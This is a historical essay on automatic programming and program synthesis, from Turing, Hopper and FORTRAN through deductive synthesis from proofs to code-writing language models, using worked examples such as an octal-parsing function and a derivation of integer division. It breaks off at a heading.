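# Automatic programming and program synthesis, from the first visions to language models that write code

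## What it means for a machine to write a program

A computer runs machine code, long sequences of numbers that stand for small instructions, and almost nobody writes machine code by hand. Programmers write in languages such as Python or Pascal, and other programs translate the text. *Automatic programming* is the old name for any method that hands part of a programmer's work to a machine. Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, called it a moving target. In the 1950s the term covered assemblers, which let programmers write short words in place of the numbers, and compilers, which translate whole programs from more readable languages. By 1992 it referred to research in artificial intelligence and nobody used it for assemblers or compilers, although Rich and Waters thought the compiled language Fortran was arguably a greater advance than anything since.

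*Program synthesis* is a narrower term that means producing a program automatically from a *specification*, a statement of what the program should do. The specification may be a formula, a few examples, a set of tests or a sentence of English. Gulwani, Polozov and Singh's *Program Synthesis* (2017) distinguishes synthesizers from compilers by their use of search. A compiler translates a fully specified program construct by construct, while a synthesizer looks through many possible programs for one that meets the user's constraints. The distinction is not always clear. Rich and Waters discussed, as another way of stating a request, the language SETL, in which a programmer writes about sets and leaves the compiler to decide how to store them. Usage has since loosened further, and *Automatic Programming* (2024), a survey of language models for code, treats "code generation" and "program synthesis"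 as synonyms.

*Dimensions in Program Synthesis* (2010) lists three parts of any synthesis method: the expression of the user's intent (how someone states the request), the space of programs to search (which programs the method considers), and the search technique (how it finds and checks one of them). Stating the request has caused trouble in every period, though it looks like the easy part.

### One request, stated several ways

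Rich and Waters specify one small problem in a series of ways. A user wants a function, EvalOctal, that takes a string of characters and returns the value of the octal number in it. Octal numbers use base 8 and so have only the digits 0 to 7; the octal number 132 is 1×64 + 3×8 + 2, or 90 in decimal. In English, the user might specify that the string may have blanks before or after the number, and that the function should return the number's value, or −1 if the string contains anything else.

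Rich and Waters's own solution, in Pascal, shows how much this request left undecided, though most readers would feel they had understood it. The function skips the leading blanks, sets a running value V to 0 and then, for each digit, multiplies V by 8 and adds the digit, so that 132 takes V through 1 and 11 to 90. If anything but blanks follows the digits, it returns −1. The request left open whether the number may carry a sign. The function accepts no sign, because the string "-1" would otherwise have the value −1, which is also the result for invalid input. The request also didn't cover numbers too large for the machine to store. The function lets them overflow, which commonly produces a wrong number without warning.

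An ideal system would ask the user about what the specification leaves out. In a dialogue that Rich and Waters invented, the system points out that the specification sets no limit on the output, although the largest available integer is 32,767. The user replies that EvalOctal should return −1 on overflow. But then every number from octal 100000 upward would give the same answer as a string of letters, because octal 77777 is exactly 32,767.

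Input-output examples remove the vagueness of English and bring in a vagueness of their own. Rich and Waters gave six, to which the right-hand column here adds the reasons:

| Input | Output | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `"132 "` | 90 | 1×64 + 3×8 + 2 |
| `" 42 "` | 34 | 4×8 + 2 |
| `" 56"` | 46 | 5×8 + 6 |
| `"-17 "` | −1 | it has a sign |
| `"2.6 "` | −1 | it has a point |
| `" 380"` | −1 | 8 is not an octal digit |

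A synthesizer does not get the reasons. It has to infer base 8 from three numbers, and the examples do not determine how to handle a plus sign, a leading zero, a fourth digit or two numbers separated by a blank. A program that only stores these six strings and their six answers fits the specification but is useless on any other input. Finding a program that fits given examples and should also work on new inputs is called *inductive synthesis*, and making it work on new inputs is the hard part. Gulwani and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with FlashFill, an Excel feature that learns text edits from examples. If the only example turns "John Smith" into "Smith, J.", millions of candidate programs may fit it, most of them nothing like what the user meant.

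The six pairs could serve as six tests, but a test is used to judge a finished program and need not suggest one. A test can also be a general check that the computer runs on every output. For EvalOctal, the check could be that any result other than −1, written in base 8, matches the digits of the string, ignoring leading zeros. A function that always returns −1 would pass this check. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, arranged such specifications along a spectrum. Tests and run-time checks cover only the inputs the program is run on, while a proof covers all possible inputs but requires a specification written as a logical formula.

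Such a formula for EvalOctal has two clauses in outline. If the string S is well formed, then V is the value of S; if S is not well formed, then V = −1. Well formed means that every character is a blank or an octal digit, that at least one is a digit, and that no blank stands between two digits. "Value" takes more work, because the formula must pin down the right answer without any recipe for computing it. Suppose the last digit stands at position j. Then the digit at each position i must equal

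⌊V / 8^(j−i)⌋ mod 8,

that is, V divided by 8^(j−i), rounded down, and then reduced to its remainder on division by 8. For the string 132 and V = 90 this gives 1, 3 and 2, as it should. But it also gives 1, 3 and 2 for V = 602, which is 1132 in octal. The formula therefore needs a further condition, that V be smaller than 8 to the power of the number of digits, here 512.

Anyone who forgot that condition would have an exact specification of the wrong function. Poesia's Stanford lecture *Code Generation* gives a cruder example of this mistake, a sorting formula that requires only that the output be in order. A program that returns the list 1, 2 for every input satisfies it. The complete octal formula excludes signs and settles the case of −1, but its integers have no upper limit, while a machine's do, and it sets no requirement for speed. It is also hard to read. Rich and Waters conceded that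 a reader would hardly see from it that V is the value of the octal number, and Gulwani and colleagues observed that complete formal specifications were often as complicated as the program itself.

English has become the usual way to ask for code, but a gap remains between the request and the program. Lahiri's example is the request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user expects 1, 2, 3, 4, while another, who wants every repeated number gone, expects 1, 3, 4. A typical language model writes code that returns 1, 2, 3, 4, and the second user may not notice the difference.

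### Which programs to consider, and how to find one

The most direct way to obtain EvalOctal by machine is to try programs one after another, shortest first, until one fits. But the number of programs quickly becomes too large. If each step of a program offers twenty choices, there are about ten trillion programs of ten steps, and doubling the number of steps squares that figure. Gulwani and colleagues reported that the best search of 2017 for shorter versions of existing machine code could cover a space of 10^79 programs, whereas finding an expert's version of MD5, a standard function for computing short fingerprints of files, would have meant exploring 10^5943. The general problem is undecidable, which means that no procedure can solve every case.

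Researchers therefore made the space smaller. A *domain-specific language* is a small programming language for one kind of task, such as editing text in spreadsheets. One for the octal problem might offer only operations that strip the outer blanks, check that all characters belong to a given set, read the digits in a given base, and return a constant. In that language, EvalOctal takes a handful of steps with few choices at each, so a search would find it almost at once. But the language could not express a program that sorts a list. Designers of such systems have to balance making the space large enough to hold the useful programs against keeping it small enough to search.

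Systems search the space in several ways. Enumeration builds programs in some order and checks each against the specification. Constraint solving turns the request into logical conditions on an unknown program and passes them to a general-purpose solver. Statistical methods use data on past programs, or random changes to a candidate, to guide the search toward likely programs. *Deductive synthesis* starts from the formula instead. The system proves that a suitable V exists for every string, in a way that allows the program to be extracted from the proof. The program is then correct for every input, provided the formula is correct. These are all *specialized methods*, designed or trained for one kind of programming task.

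### What a language model does

A language model starts from a different task, predicting how a text continues. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the opening "So long and thanks for" as an example. Given these words, a model computes a probability for every possible next word, perhaps 44 percent for "all" and 33 percent for "the". To produce text, the computer picks one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation on the longer text, a process called *sampling*. The model actually works with *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. One twelve-word German sentence in the textbook comes to 27 tokens.

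A *large language model* does the calculation with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. At first its predictions are useless. In *pretraining*, a training program runs the network over a very large body of text, compares its prediction at each token with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters to make the right token slightly more probable. Nobody programs grammar or facts into the network, but arithmetic, for example, helps in predicting the word after "The square root of 4 is". Code is also text, and the more the network captures of how functions for reading numbers work, the better it predicts the next token in many such functions.

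The share of code in pretraining data varies. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, compared four pretraining mixtures with published compositions and found code shares of 0, 6.1, 7.1 and 12.0 percent. The mixture with 7.1 percent belongs to Olmo 3, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the model's entire development process in *Olmo 3*. The model was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, so even this small share comes to roughly 400 billion tokens of code.

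A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early OpenAI model that, when a user asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, replied with another, similar request. *Fine-tuning*, which is further training on a narrower set of data, teaches the model to respond to requests, typically using many thousands of instructions and good responses. *Reinforcement learning*, or training by reward, often follows. The model produces answers, a program scores them, and the training raises the probability of answers like the successful ones. For code, the score usually comes from running tests. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining and two shorter follow-up stages took about 47 days, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took about nine.

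When such a model is given the English request for EvalOctal, the request becomes the beginning of a text, the *prompt*, and the model adds a program token by token. A second attempt may produce a different program, such as one that accepts "+17" where the first returned −1. A setting called temperature controls how far sampling strays from the most probable tokens. Poesia explains that raising it makes the programs more varied but each one less likely to be right. One can also sample a hundred programs, run them on the six examples and throw out those that fail. Procedures of this kind, which leave the trained model unchanged, are called *test-time strategies*. In a *coding agent*, the model can produce commands as well as text. Other software runs the commands and adds the results to the prompt for the next step, so the model can read files, run tests and revise its code many times.

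With a language model, the three parts of a synthesis method are a request in any form that fits into text, a space of every program the model can write in any language, and a search by sampling. Sampling does not guarantee a correct program, and Lahiri calls the output "plausible by construction" rather than correct by construction. Jurafsky and Martin also report that language models tend to avoid clarifying questions and so make wrong assumptions about what users want. A model is therefore unlikely to hold the conversation about numbers above 32,767 that Rich and Waters imagined.

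General and specialized methods are not cleanly divided, because a model can learn by a general method, next-token prediction, from rather specialized data. After pretraining, the Olmo 3 team trained its model on another 100 billion tokens, chosen partly to improve the model's code. *CWM* (2025) describes a model for research on code generation. Code makes up about 30 percent of that model's first 8 trillion training tokens and a larger share of the next 5 trillion.

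Until about 2020, most researchers expected machines to write programs using theorem provers, programming knowledge hand-coded by experts, or search in small languages. Rich and Waters gave English little room among their forms of input because they judged conversation with a machine to be far beyond the artificial intelligence of 1992. Then OpenAI's GPT-3, a model pretrained on general text, wrote simple Python functions from descriptions, although Poesia notes that nobody had explicitly trained it to do so. Why did so many capable people expect a purpose-built method to succeed, and how much of the later progress came from general pretraining, according to the evidence?

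## What the early writers promised

Before any computer had run a program from its own memory, Alan Turing proposed that computers should do some of the programming. In late 1945, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, he finished a design for a computer called the ACE. *Turing's Zeitgeist* (Carpenter and Doran, 2014) quotes his view that its programmers would be mathematicians with "a certain puzzle-solving ability", and that their work need never become a drudge, because "any processes that are quite mechanical may be turned over to the machine itself". In a 1947 lecture, he said that programmers were liable to lose their jobs to the machine, because once a programming technique became stereotyped, someone could write a program that let the computer apply it unaided. He expected some programmers to resist by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish".

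Turing promised that a machine could take over a piece of programming, but only once people understood that piece well enough to reduce it to a routine. On that view, every advance needs a designer who already knows how to do the step, which is one reason purpose-built methods looked like the natural approach.

Hardly anyone read the 1945 text. The laboratory made a limited number of copies, had none left by 1948, and reissued the report only in 1972. Other early ideas were also little known. Knuth and Trabb Pardo (1976), in *The Early Development of Programming Languages*, found that Charles Babbage had wondered in July 1836 whether the punched cards that directed his planned calculating engine could make it punch further cards. They also describe a notation for stating any computation, which the German engineer Konrad Zuse worked out in an Alpine village in 1945 after Allied bombs had destroyed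 most of his computers. His manuscript, which included 49 pages of chess-playing procedures, was not published in full until 1972. Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, wrote that his team at IBM had known nothing of Zuse's work. The promises that programmers heard came from Americans in the early 1950s who had computers to sell or to keep in use.

### Hopper's compilers

Grace Hopper programmed a Navy computer, the Harvard Mark I, during World War II, and in 1949 joined the company that was building UNIVAC, the first large commercial computer. In *Keynote Address*, a talk to a conference on the history of programming languages, Hopper (1978) recalled that programmers at the time kept useful pieces of code, called subroutines, in notebooks and copied them by hand into each new program. A subroutine's lines were numbered from 0, so anyone who copied one in at line 300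 had to add 300 to every line number it referred to. Hopper said programmers were lousy adders and lousy copyists, who would turn a 4 into the symbol for a space and a B into a 13. They did this work by hand even though the computer in the same room was built to copy accurately and add.

Between October 1951 and May 1952 Hopper wrote A-0, a program that did this work. The user listed call words, each standing for a subroutine in a library, and followed each one with its inputs and results. A-0 fetched the subroutines, corrected their line numbers and wrote them out one after another. When a subroutine had to jump ahead to one that A-0 had not yet placed, A-0 sent the jump to a reserved corner of memory and completed it when it reached the later subroutine. Hopper took this idea from the forward pass in women's basketball. The program was called a "compiler" because gathering things from a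 library is compiling them.

The "Establishment", as Hopper called it, kept objecting that computers could only do arithmetic and lacked human imagination and dexterity. Hopper answered that the person who wrote the compiler supplied the dexterity. In 1952 she made what she called the alarming statement that she could make a computer do anything she could completely define. Turing had set the same condition, and completely defining a task is hard, as the octal function showed.

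Hopper wanted compilers for practical reasons. The Mark I did three additions a second and UNIVAC did 3,000, but programmers had not sped up to match. More and more people with problems to solve also refused to learn machine code, and Hopper wanted to serve these "plain, ordinary people". She gave this account 26 years later, to people who no longer needed convincing. Her early compilers did less than the word now suggests, and Backus judged that in early 1954 her A-2, the main successor to A-0, was less convenient for the programmer than most of its rivals.

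### What FORTRAN forecast and what it delivered

Writing in the late 1970s, Backus found it hard to convey how skeptical programmers had been of automatic programming in 1954. The existing systems slowed computers down by a factor of five or ten, and experience with them had convinced programmers that no machine could write efficient code. Publicity had added to their doubts. Backus described unnamed "visionaries" who advertised systems with "almost human abilities" to understand users, but these turned out to be clerical programs, full of exceptions and hard to use.

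The argument for trying anyway was financial. At a typical computer center in 1954, programmers cost at least as much as the computer, so they accounted for at least half the bill. Debugging, or finding errors, took up a quarter to a half of the computer's time, which could add another quarter of the bill. Writing and correcting programs could therefore consume three-quarters of everything the center spent, and that share would rise as computers got cheaper. Backus made this case to IBM in late 1953, and IBM paid for the project for years without ever asking for a formal budget.

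The IBM 704 made it harder to build a translator that was efficient enough. Earlier computers did arithmetic on fractional numbers through subroutines so slow that they masked a translator's inefficiency. The 704 had this arithmetic in its circuits and did it ten times faster, which made the inefficiency noticeable. Backus's team believed that if FORTRAN's programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones, its acceptance would be in serious danger.

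In November 1954, with most of the translator still unwritten, the team published a preliminary report. It forecast that FORTRAN programs would run in about the same time as laboriously handwritten ones. Backus later said this claim rested more on faith than on knowledge. The report also forecast that FORTRAN would virtually eliminate coding and debugging, and that problems would cost less than half as much to solve.

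The translator took two and a half years and about 18 person-years of work, and reached customers in April 1957. To find a root of a quadratic equation, a programmer could now write one line:

`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

Here `**` means "to the power of" and `SQRTF` is the square root. The resulting machine code calculated B/2.0 once, although it occurs twice in the line, and squared it by multiplying instead of calling the slower general routine for powers. Such savings kept FORTRAN programs nearly as fast as handwritten code.

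Backus reported on the first year and a half in a 1958 paper, also called *Automatic Programming*. Some sixty sites had the system, and it was thought to produce more than half of the machine instructions written for their computers. The best cost figures came from the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract and kept careful records. There, each debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much as before. Users found that the programs ran about as fast as handwritten ones, and the time from start to finish often fell by a factor of ten.

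These are the maker's own numbers, and the cost figure comes from one firm, but they can be compared with the forecast. Backus estimated that programming and debugging usually made up between a half and three-quarters of the total cost of solving a problem. If FORTRAN cut that part to a quarter of its former cost and changed nothing else, the total fell to between 44 and 63 percent of the old one. The forecast of less than half was about right for sites where programming made up the largest share of the cost. The speed forecast held too. Coding and debugging became much cheaper, but a FORTRAN programmer still had to work out the procedure, state it line by line and find the mistakes.

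Backus ended the 1958 paper, published in FORTRAN's second year, with the hope that general progress in artificial intelligence would make programming easier. He wrote that turning a stated task into an efficient program could reasonably count as thinking, and that as researchers found more general ways to mechanize thought, users would be able to ask for programs with "increasing ease and brevity".

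### A higher-level language, or something more

The software engineer David Parnas thought the name "automatic programming" had promised too much from the start. In 1985 he was arguing that nobody could write trustworthy software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, and he considered whether automatic programming might make it possible. The oldest paper he knew on the subject, which Saul Gorn wrote in the 1940s, was about an assembler. People later used the name for compilers, and Parnas concluded that it had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time.

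He supported this by arguing that if the specification describes a procedure, writing it is programming, and little has changed. If it describes only the result, the program the machine derives from it is usually far too slow. People also make mistakes in specifications, as they do in programs, so a better translator would not necessarily make software more reliable.

The researchers who took up the term "automatic programming" in the 1970s meant something more by it. Patricia Goldberg of IBM, in her mid-1970s paper *Automatic Programming*, described the aim as making the computer more accessible to people who do not program. In *A Global View of Automatic Programming* (1973), Balzer conjectured that any problem a computer can solve can be described wholly in the terms of its own field. The user would supply that description and the system would do the rest. The US Defense Department's research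 agency, ARPA, paid for the work. In *Domain-Independent Automatic Programming* (1974), Balzer, Greenfeld and colleagues wrote that the work aimed at "vast improvement" in the efficiency and quality of software production, with the armed forces' many different application programs in mind.

Users then turned out to need help writing the specification. In 1977 Balzer et al., in *Informality in Program Specifications*, proposed letting users give partial descriptions that a tool would complete from context, and tried a prototype on a few examples. By the time of Parnas's essays, Balzer (1985) had widened the definition of automatic programming to require not only an automatic compiler but also ways to acquire the specification, check that it was the intended one, and turn it, possibly interactively, into a form the compiler could handle. Parnas and Balzer agreed about the compiler but differed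 over whether the rest was a solvable research problem or simply the programmer's job under a new name.

### Why only two wishes out of three

The fullest account of what people hoped for comes from Rich and Waters, who thought it unachievable and called it the "cocktail party" description of automatic programming. In this description, there will be no more programming. The end user, who needs to know only the field of application, will write a brief requirement, and the system, which needs to know only about programming, will produce an efficient program. The system would deal directly with end users, work equally well in every field, and need no human help.

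Rich and Waters begin their objection with how a company gets a new accounting system. A manager writes a short, vague requirement. An accounting expert turns it into a detailed one, in the language of accountants. A systems analyst, who has to understand both accounting and programming, converts that into a specification, and a programmer writes the code. A person who knows nothing about programming never talks directly to a person who knows nothing about accounting. A brief description works only when the hearer knows at least as much about the subject as the speaker and can fill in what the speaker left out. A system that takes brief requests from end users must therefore be an expert in their field. If it is also general purpose, it must be an expert in every field, and they saw "no hint" that artificial intelligence was anywhere near such superhuman performance.

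Giving up any one of the three features removes the difficulty, because a person can then supply the missing knowledge. Rich and Waters sorted the research of their day by which feature it gave up. The last column below shows what their argument implies.

| Approach | Feature given up | Form it took by 1992 | Who knows the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | Direct use by end users | Compilers for "very high-level" languages | The programmer who writes the input |
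| Narrow-domain | General purpose | Program generators for a single field | The builders of the generator |
| Assistant | Full automation | Editors, program analyzers and other linked tools | The programmer at the keyboard |

Their own project at MIT, the Programmer's Apprentice, took the assistant approach.

The argument for the trade-off was about the machines of 1992, and Rich and Waters called the impossibility "pragmatic". It depends on the premise that no system can know most fields at once, so it does not apply to a system that does.

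A 1988 article by the same authors listed five myths behind the cocktail-party description, and the 1992 report lists six. The trade-off already contradicts two of the six: that a system for end users needs no knowledge of their field, and that all three features can be combined. The other four are mostly about users and what they want, so a more knowledgeable machine would not eliminate them.

Rich and Waters rejected the idea that a requirement can be complete, using the cash machine as their example. It is easy to say that the customer inserts a card, enters a password, picks an account and receives money. But a complete requirement would also specify the layout of every screen and receipt, the protection of the password file against fraud inside the bank, the response time, and what should happen after each possible error by the customer, the machine, the central computer or the telephone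 lines. Defenders of the idea compare a requirement to a legal contract. Rich and Waters replied that contracts work only when both sides act in good faith, because a party determined to cheat can always do so within the letter of the text. They wanted a system to make reasonable assumptions about whatever the user left out, rather than do the least that the words allowed.

They also called it a myth that programming runs in one direction, from requirement to program. Users begin with a vague idea and find out what they want by looking at early versions. Users also want advice, for instance that a slightly looser requirement would allow a much faster program. A system would therefore have to explain its assumptions so that users could correct them.

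Rich and Waters used spreadsheets to argue against the belief that programming will disappear. Spreadsheets did free many people from depending on programmers, but keeping a complicated one working for years is very like maintaining a program, so its users had become programmers themselves. The last myth is that large team projects will disappear because programs will get shorter. Rich and Waters argued that demand for software is too elastic for that, and that people would use the savings for applications that were "enormous rather than merely huge". They compared the systems of the future to vacuum cleaners, which save a great deal of labor but still leave plenty, rather than to self-cleaning ovens, whose owners only push a button.

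### Asking in English

The end user in the cocktail-party description would most naturally write in English. Jean Sammet of IBM argued in a 1966 article that English should serve as a programming language. In the 1970s George Heidorn wrote a system that let a user describe a waiting-line problem in an English dialogue and then produced a program to simulate it. Rich and Waters cite Heidorn's 1976 survey and Gregory Ruth's 1978 work as the early research on the subject.

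Edsger Dijkstra, a founder of the study of programming as a mathematical discipline, thought the whole aim was mistaken. In a 1978 note on the foolishness of programming in natural language, he argued that people had misread the strictness of formal notation as a burden, when its few, simple rules exclude all sorts of nonsense that is nearly impossible to avoid in ordinary speech. He cited the history of mathematics, which had stalled for centuries while people wrote it in words and had advanced quickly after they adopted symbols. He guessed that if computers had accepted only ordinary language from the beginning, people would have spent their best efforts working their way back to a formal notation.

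Rich and Waters valued English for the looseness that Dijkstra distrusted. They thought its grammar mattered least and its vocabulary most, because a phrase like "octal number" brings a whole definition with it. They also considered informality essential, since it let people begin with an almost-right description and correct it step by step. Dijkstra thought a description must be precise before the machine starts work, or the user does not really know what he has asked for. In Rich and Waters's view, it could become precise through an exchange with the machine, once a machine could take part in one.

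### Whose expectations these are

It is hard to tell from these writings how likely anyone thought success was. FORTRAN's 1954 report is the most useful because it gave a speed and a cost that users could check within a few years. The "vast improvement" of 1974 is an aim, stated in a report to the agency funding the research, where researchers are unlikely to admit doubts. The cocktail-party description comes from its critics, who don't attribute it to anyone. The skeptics of the 1950s appear here mainly in the recollections of Hopper and Backus, whom they had doubted.

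Nearly all the early writers planned to work out what programmers know or do and build it into a system designed for the purpose. The clearest exception is Backus's closing remark of 1958, which named no technique.

Working programmers and the firms that bought automatic programming systems seldom wrote about where the research would lead, and the ordinary people Hopper built compilers for wrote about it even less. Researchers who thought the goal hopeless had little reason to publish on it. People studying the statistics of text in 1985 also had little reason to, though their guesses about programs written by a text predictor would be useful now.

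## What logic could show: programs taken from proofs

In the late 1960s a few researchers began to treat programming as a kind of theorem proving. Their method, deductive synthesis, extracts a program from a proof that every input has an acceptable output. They wanted theorem provers, which are programs that search for proofs, to produce these proofs.

The clearest early account comes from Manna and Waldinger (1978), in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*. Zohar Manna worked at Stanford and Richard Waldinger at the nearby institute SRI. They put every request in the same form: given an input a that meets a condition P, find a z such that R(a, z) holds. For whole-number square roots, the input is an integer n that is not negative, and R requires that z² ≤ n < (z+1)², so that 10 gives 3. To get a program, the system proves the theorem

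for every a, if P(a), then there is a z such that R(a, z).

### The larger of two numbers

Suppose a user wants the larger of two whole numbers, x and y. The formula that specifies the answer z needs three conditions: z is at least x, z is at least y, and z equals x or y. The third is easy to forget, and without it a program that returned |x| + |y| would satisfy the formula.

The proof must be constructive, which means it must show how to find z. A proof that assumes no such z exists and reaches a contradiction would establish the theorem, but it may not provide a value for the program to return.

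Manna and Waldinger recorded the construction in a table with one column for what remains to be proved and another for the output so far. In each row, if the goal is true, the output beside it meets the specification. Their rules give the following derivation for this problem.

| Step | Goal | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start with the specification | z ≥ x and z ≥ y and (z = x or z = y) | z |
| 2. Put x for z in row 1 | x ≥ y | x |
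| 3. Put y for z in row 1 | y ≥ x | y |
| 4. Restate row 3 | not (x ≥ y) | y |
| 5. Combine rows 2 and 4 | true | if x ≥ y then x else y |

In row 2 most of the goal disappears, because x ≥ x and x = x are always true. Row 4 uses the fact that y ≥ x must hold whenever x ≥ y fails. So x is an acceptable answer if x ≥ y holds, and y is acceptable otherwise. The proof covers both cases, and the system joins their outputs into one expression with x ≥ y as the test. Nothing remains to be proved, so the last output is the program.

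Every split into cases in such a proof becomes an if-then-else in the program, so the test must be one that a computer can carry out. A proof could split on whether some other program ever stops running, but no general procedure can decide that, so the result would not be a usable program.

### How induction becomes recursion

Most useful programs repeat a step as often as the input requires. One way to do this is *recursion*, in which a function calls itself on a smaller input. Recursion corresponds to mathematical induction in a proof, where the prover may assume that a statement holds for all smaller numbers when proving it for a given one.

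Manna and Waldinger's main example is the quotient of two whole numbers, such as 3 for 17 divided by 5, with 2 left over. Given i ≥ 0 and j > 0, the task is to find a y such that, for some z,

i = y·j + z and 0 ≤ z < j.

The derivation first tries 0 for y. Then y·j is 0, so z must equal i, and the only remaining goal is i < j. So 0 is the right value for y whenever i is smaller than j.

It next tries a y that is one more than some other number, y₁ + 1. Now y·j equals y₁·j + j, and moving the extra j to the other side gives

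i − j = y₁·j + z and 0 ≤ z < j.

This is the original goal with i − j in place of i. By induction the proof may assume that the program, div, already works on smaller inputs, so it can take div(i − j, j) for y₁, and the output becomes div(i − j, j) + 1. Two conditions come with the assumption. The new input i − j must be smaller than i, which is true because j is positive, and it must not be negative, so j can be at most i. Joining the two cases gives the program:

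`div(i, j) = if i < j then 0 else div(i - j, j) + 1`

For 17 and 5, the function calls itself on 12, 7 and 2, returns 0 for 2, and then adds 1 three times. The proof also guarantees that the program stops, because a whole number that is never negative cannot shrink forever. If the system records z instead of y, the same proof yields a program for the remainder.

The prover also has to decide when to try induction, since adding an assumption for every goal would make the search too large. Under Manna and Waldinger's rule, it waits until the search produces a goal that matches the original except for its input, as happened with i − j.

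The formula does not mention speed, and this program calls itself a billion times to divide a billion by 1. Manna and Waldinger showed by hand that their method could turn a slow program for reversing a list into a faster one, but they warned that it would not reliably favor faster programs unless someone added a requirement for efficiency.

### What the systems derived, and with how much help

The idea of reading a program off a proof was about ten years older than this version. Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, reported experiments at the Stanford Research Institute with a prover called QA3. QA3 worked by refutation, which meant it assumed that the wanted object did not exist and combined statements until it reached a contradiction. Green attached an extra term to the assumption to record what the prover substituted for the unknown object, so the term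 held the answer when the contradiction appeared. In one example, the axioms stated that an object was at point b and that a robot could push it from b to c and from c to d. When asked whether the object could be at d, QA3 returned the two pushes in the right order.

The same procedure produced programs when given axioms about the programming language LISP. QA3's first program sorted a pair of different numbers, putting the smaller one first. The result was modest because Green's formula for the task already stated that the output was the input if its first number was smaller, and the input reversed otherwise.

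Sorting a whole list was much harder. Green supplied a function that inserts a number into a sorted list, the name of the new sorting function, the number of its inputs, and the induction hypothesis that the sorting function already worked on everything after the first element. QA3 only had to find that an empty list stays empty and that any other list needs its first element inserted into the sorted remainder. It failed to find this in a reasonable time, although Green found a proof by hand using the same rules. Green then rewrote the axioms, and QA3 produced the program. To get better results, users often had to change how QA3 searched, which took from a few minutes to several days and averaged about a day.

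In the same year, *PROW* (Waldinger and Lee, 1969) described a system that wrote LISP programs from specifications in logic. Waldinger and Lee stated that these programs contained no logical errors and did not need debugging. According to Green, PROW left all knowledge of LISP to a separate stage that translated the finished proof, so the prover had fewer irrelevant facts to try. *Towards Automatic Program Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1970) extended the approach to programs on numbers, lists and trees. The journal version, *Toward Automatic Program Synthesis* (1971), also used it to convert recursive programs into loops, which often made them much faster.

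Expectations soon fell. An undated SRI proposal, *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, attributed the "disappointing performance" of earlier work partly to weak theorem provers, and suggested that theorem proving might be the wrong approach to some programming tasks. Manna and Waldinger also moved away from theorem proving. *Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1979) describes their next system, DEDALUS, which repeatedly rewrote a specification until it became a program. It had more than a hundred rewriting rules, most of them about numbers, lists and other subject matter, and a few about programming itself, such as when to introduce a recursive call.

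By the time that account appeared in a journal, the two had changed their minds. DEDALUS had needed a theorem prover anyway, to show that its recursive calls would end. It also had to finish exploring one goal before turning to another, and it could not derive the quotient program or a program to find the last element of a list. The 1978 method derived both, but only on paper, because nobody had implemented it yet. In *Deductive Synthesis Of The Unification Algorithm*, Manna and Waldinger (1981) derived a more serious program, one that finds a common form for two expressions and that theorem provers rely on. They did the derivation by hand and wrote that no existing system could do it automatically.

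These reports are good evidence that the method works in principle, since anyone can check the derivations line by line, but weak evidence of how well it would have handled larger or harder problems. The builders chose the problems, the programs printed by Green and by Manna and Waldinger are only a few lines long, and people rather than machines produced the hardest derivations.

### Three obstacles

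Researchers complained most about the amount of search required. Manna and Waldinger's rules, even without induction, were strong enough in theory to prove every valid statement of first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists", but the prover had to find each proof among a growing number of useless statements. In one of their small examples, the main rule could combine a goal with a known fact in four ways. One gave a useful new goal, and the other three gave "false", which could not help the proof. A filter adapted from other work blocked those three, but in a longer search every new statement can combine with many earlier ones. Green noted that when a prover hits its time limit, the user learns only that it found no proof, and so cannot tell an impossible request from a difficult one.

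Programs that never finish, such as an elevator controller that must keep reacting to new inputs, pose a different problem. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked whether a procedure could take a formula about endless streams of inputs and outputs and either build a circuit that satisfied it or establish that none existed. For these programs, proving that a correct output exists for every input is not enough. Suppose a light must be on exactly when someone will press a button one second later. Every sequence of presses has a correct sequence of lights, but no circuit can produce it, because the circuit would have to know about each press a second in advance.

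J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber showed in 1969 that Church's procedure exists. In 1989 Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner worked out how long it takes for specifications in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "every request is eventually granted". In the worst case the time grows as an exponential of an exponential of the formula's length. If a formula of length n takes 2^(2^n) steps, then one of length 5 takes about four billion steps, and one of length 10 takes a number of steps with more than three hundred digits. The following year they showed that if the program consists of several parts that each see only some of the inputs, no procedure can solve the problem in general. These theorems concern the hardest cases, and researchers later found useful restricted kinds of formula that computers can handle much faster. No future method can remove the worst case for the full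 notation.

The remaining obstacle is writing the formula. Green thought that a test for a correct answer was often much easier to write than a program that finds one. This is true for the larger of two numbers, but the advantage can disappear, as it did with the formula for octal numbers. A formula can also fail to express what its writer intended. Green's definition of sorting required the output to contain the same elements as the input, with each one smaller than the next. If the input contains the number 2 twice, the only list that meets these conditions contains it once. Green avoided the problem by assuming that the input had no repeated numbers.

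The approach survived mainly in tools that leave the proof to people. In the proof assistant Coq, a user guides the proof, the computer checks each step, and a command extracts a program from the proof. Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze (2025), in *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation*, describe a milestone of such work, CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. Writing such a proof takes far more human labor than ordinary programming, so very little software has one.

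### Language models write the proofs

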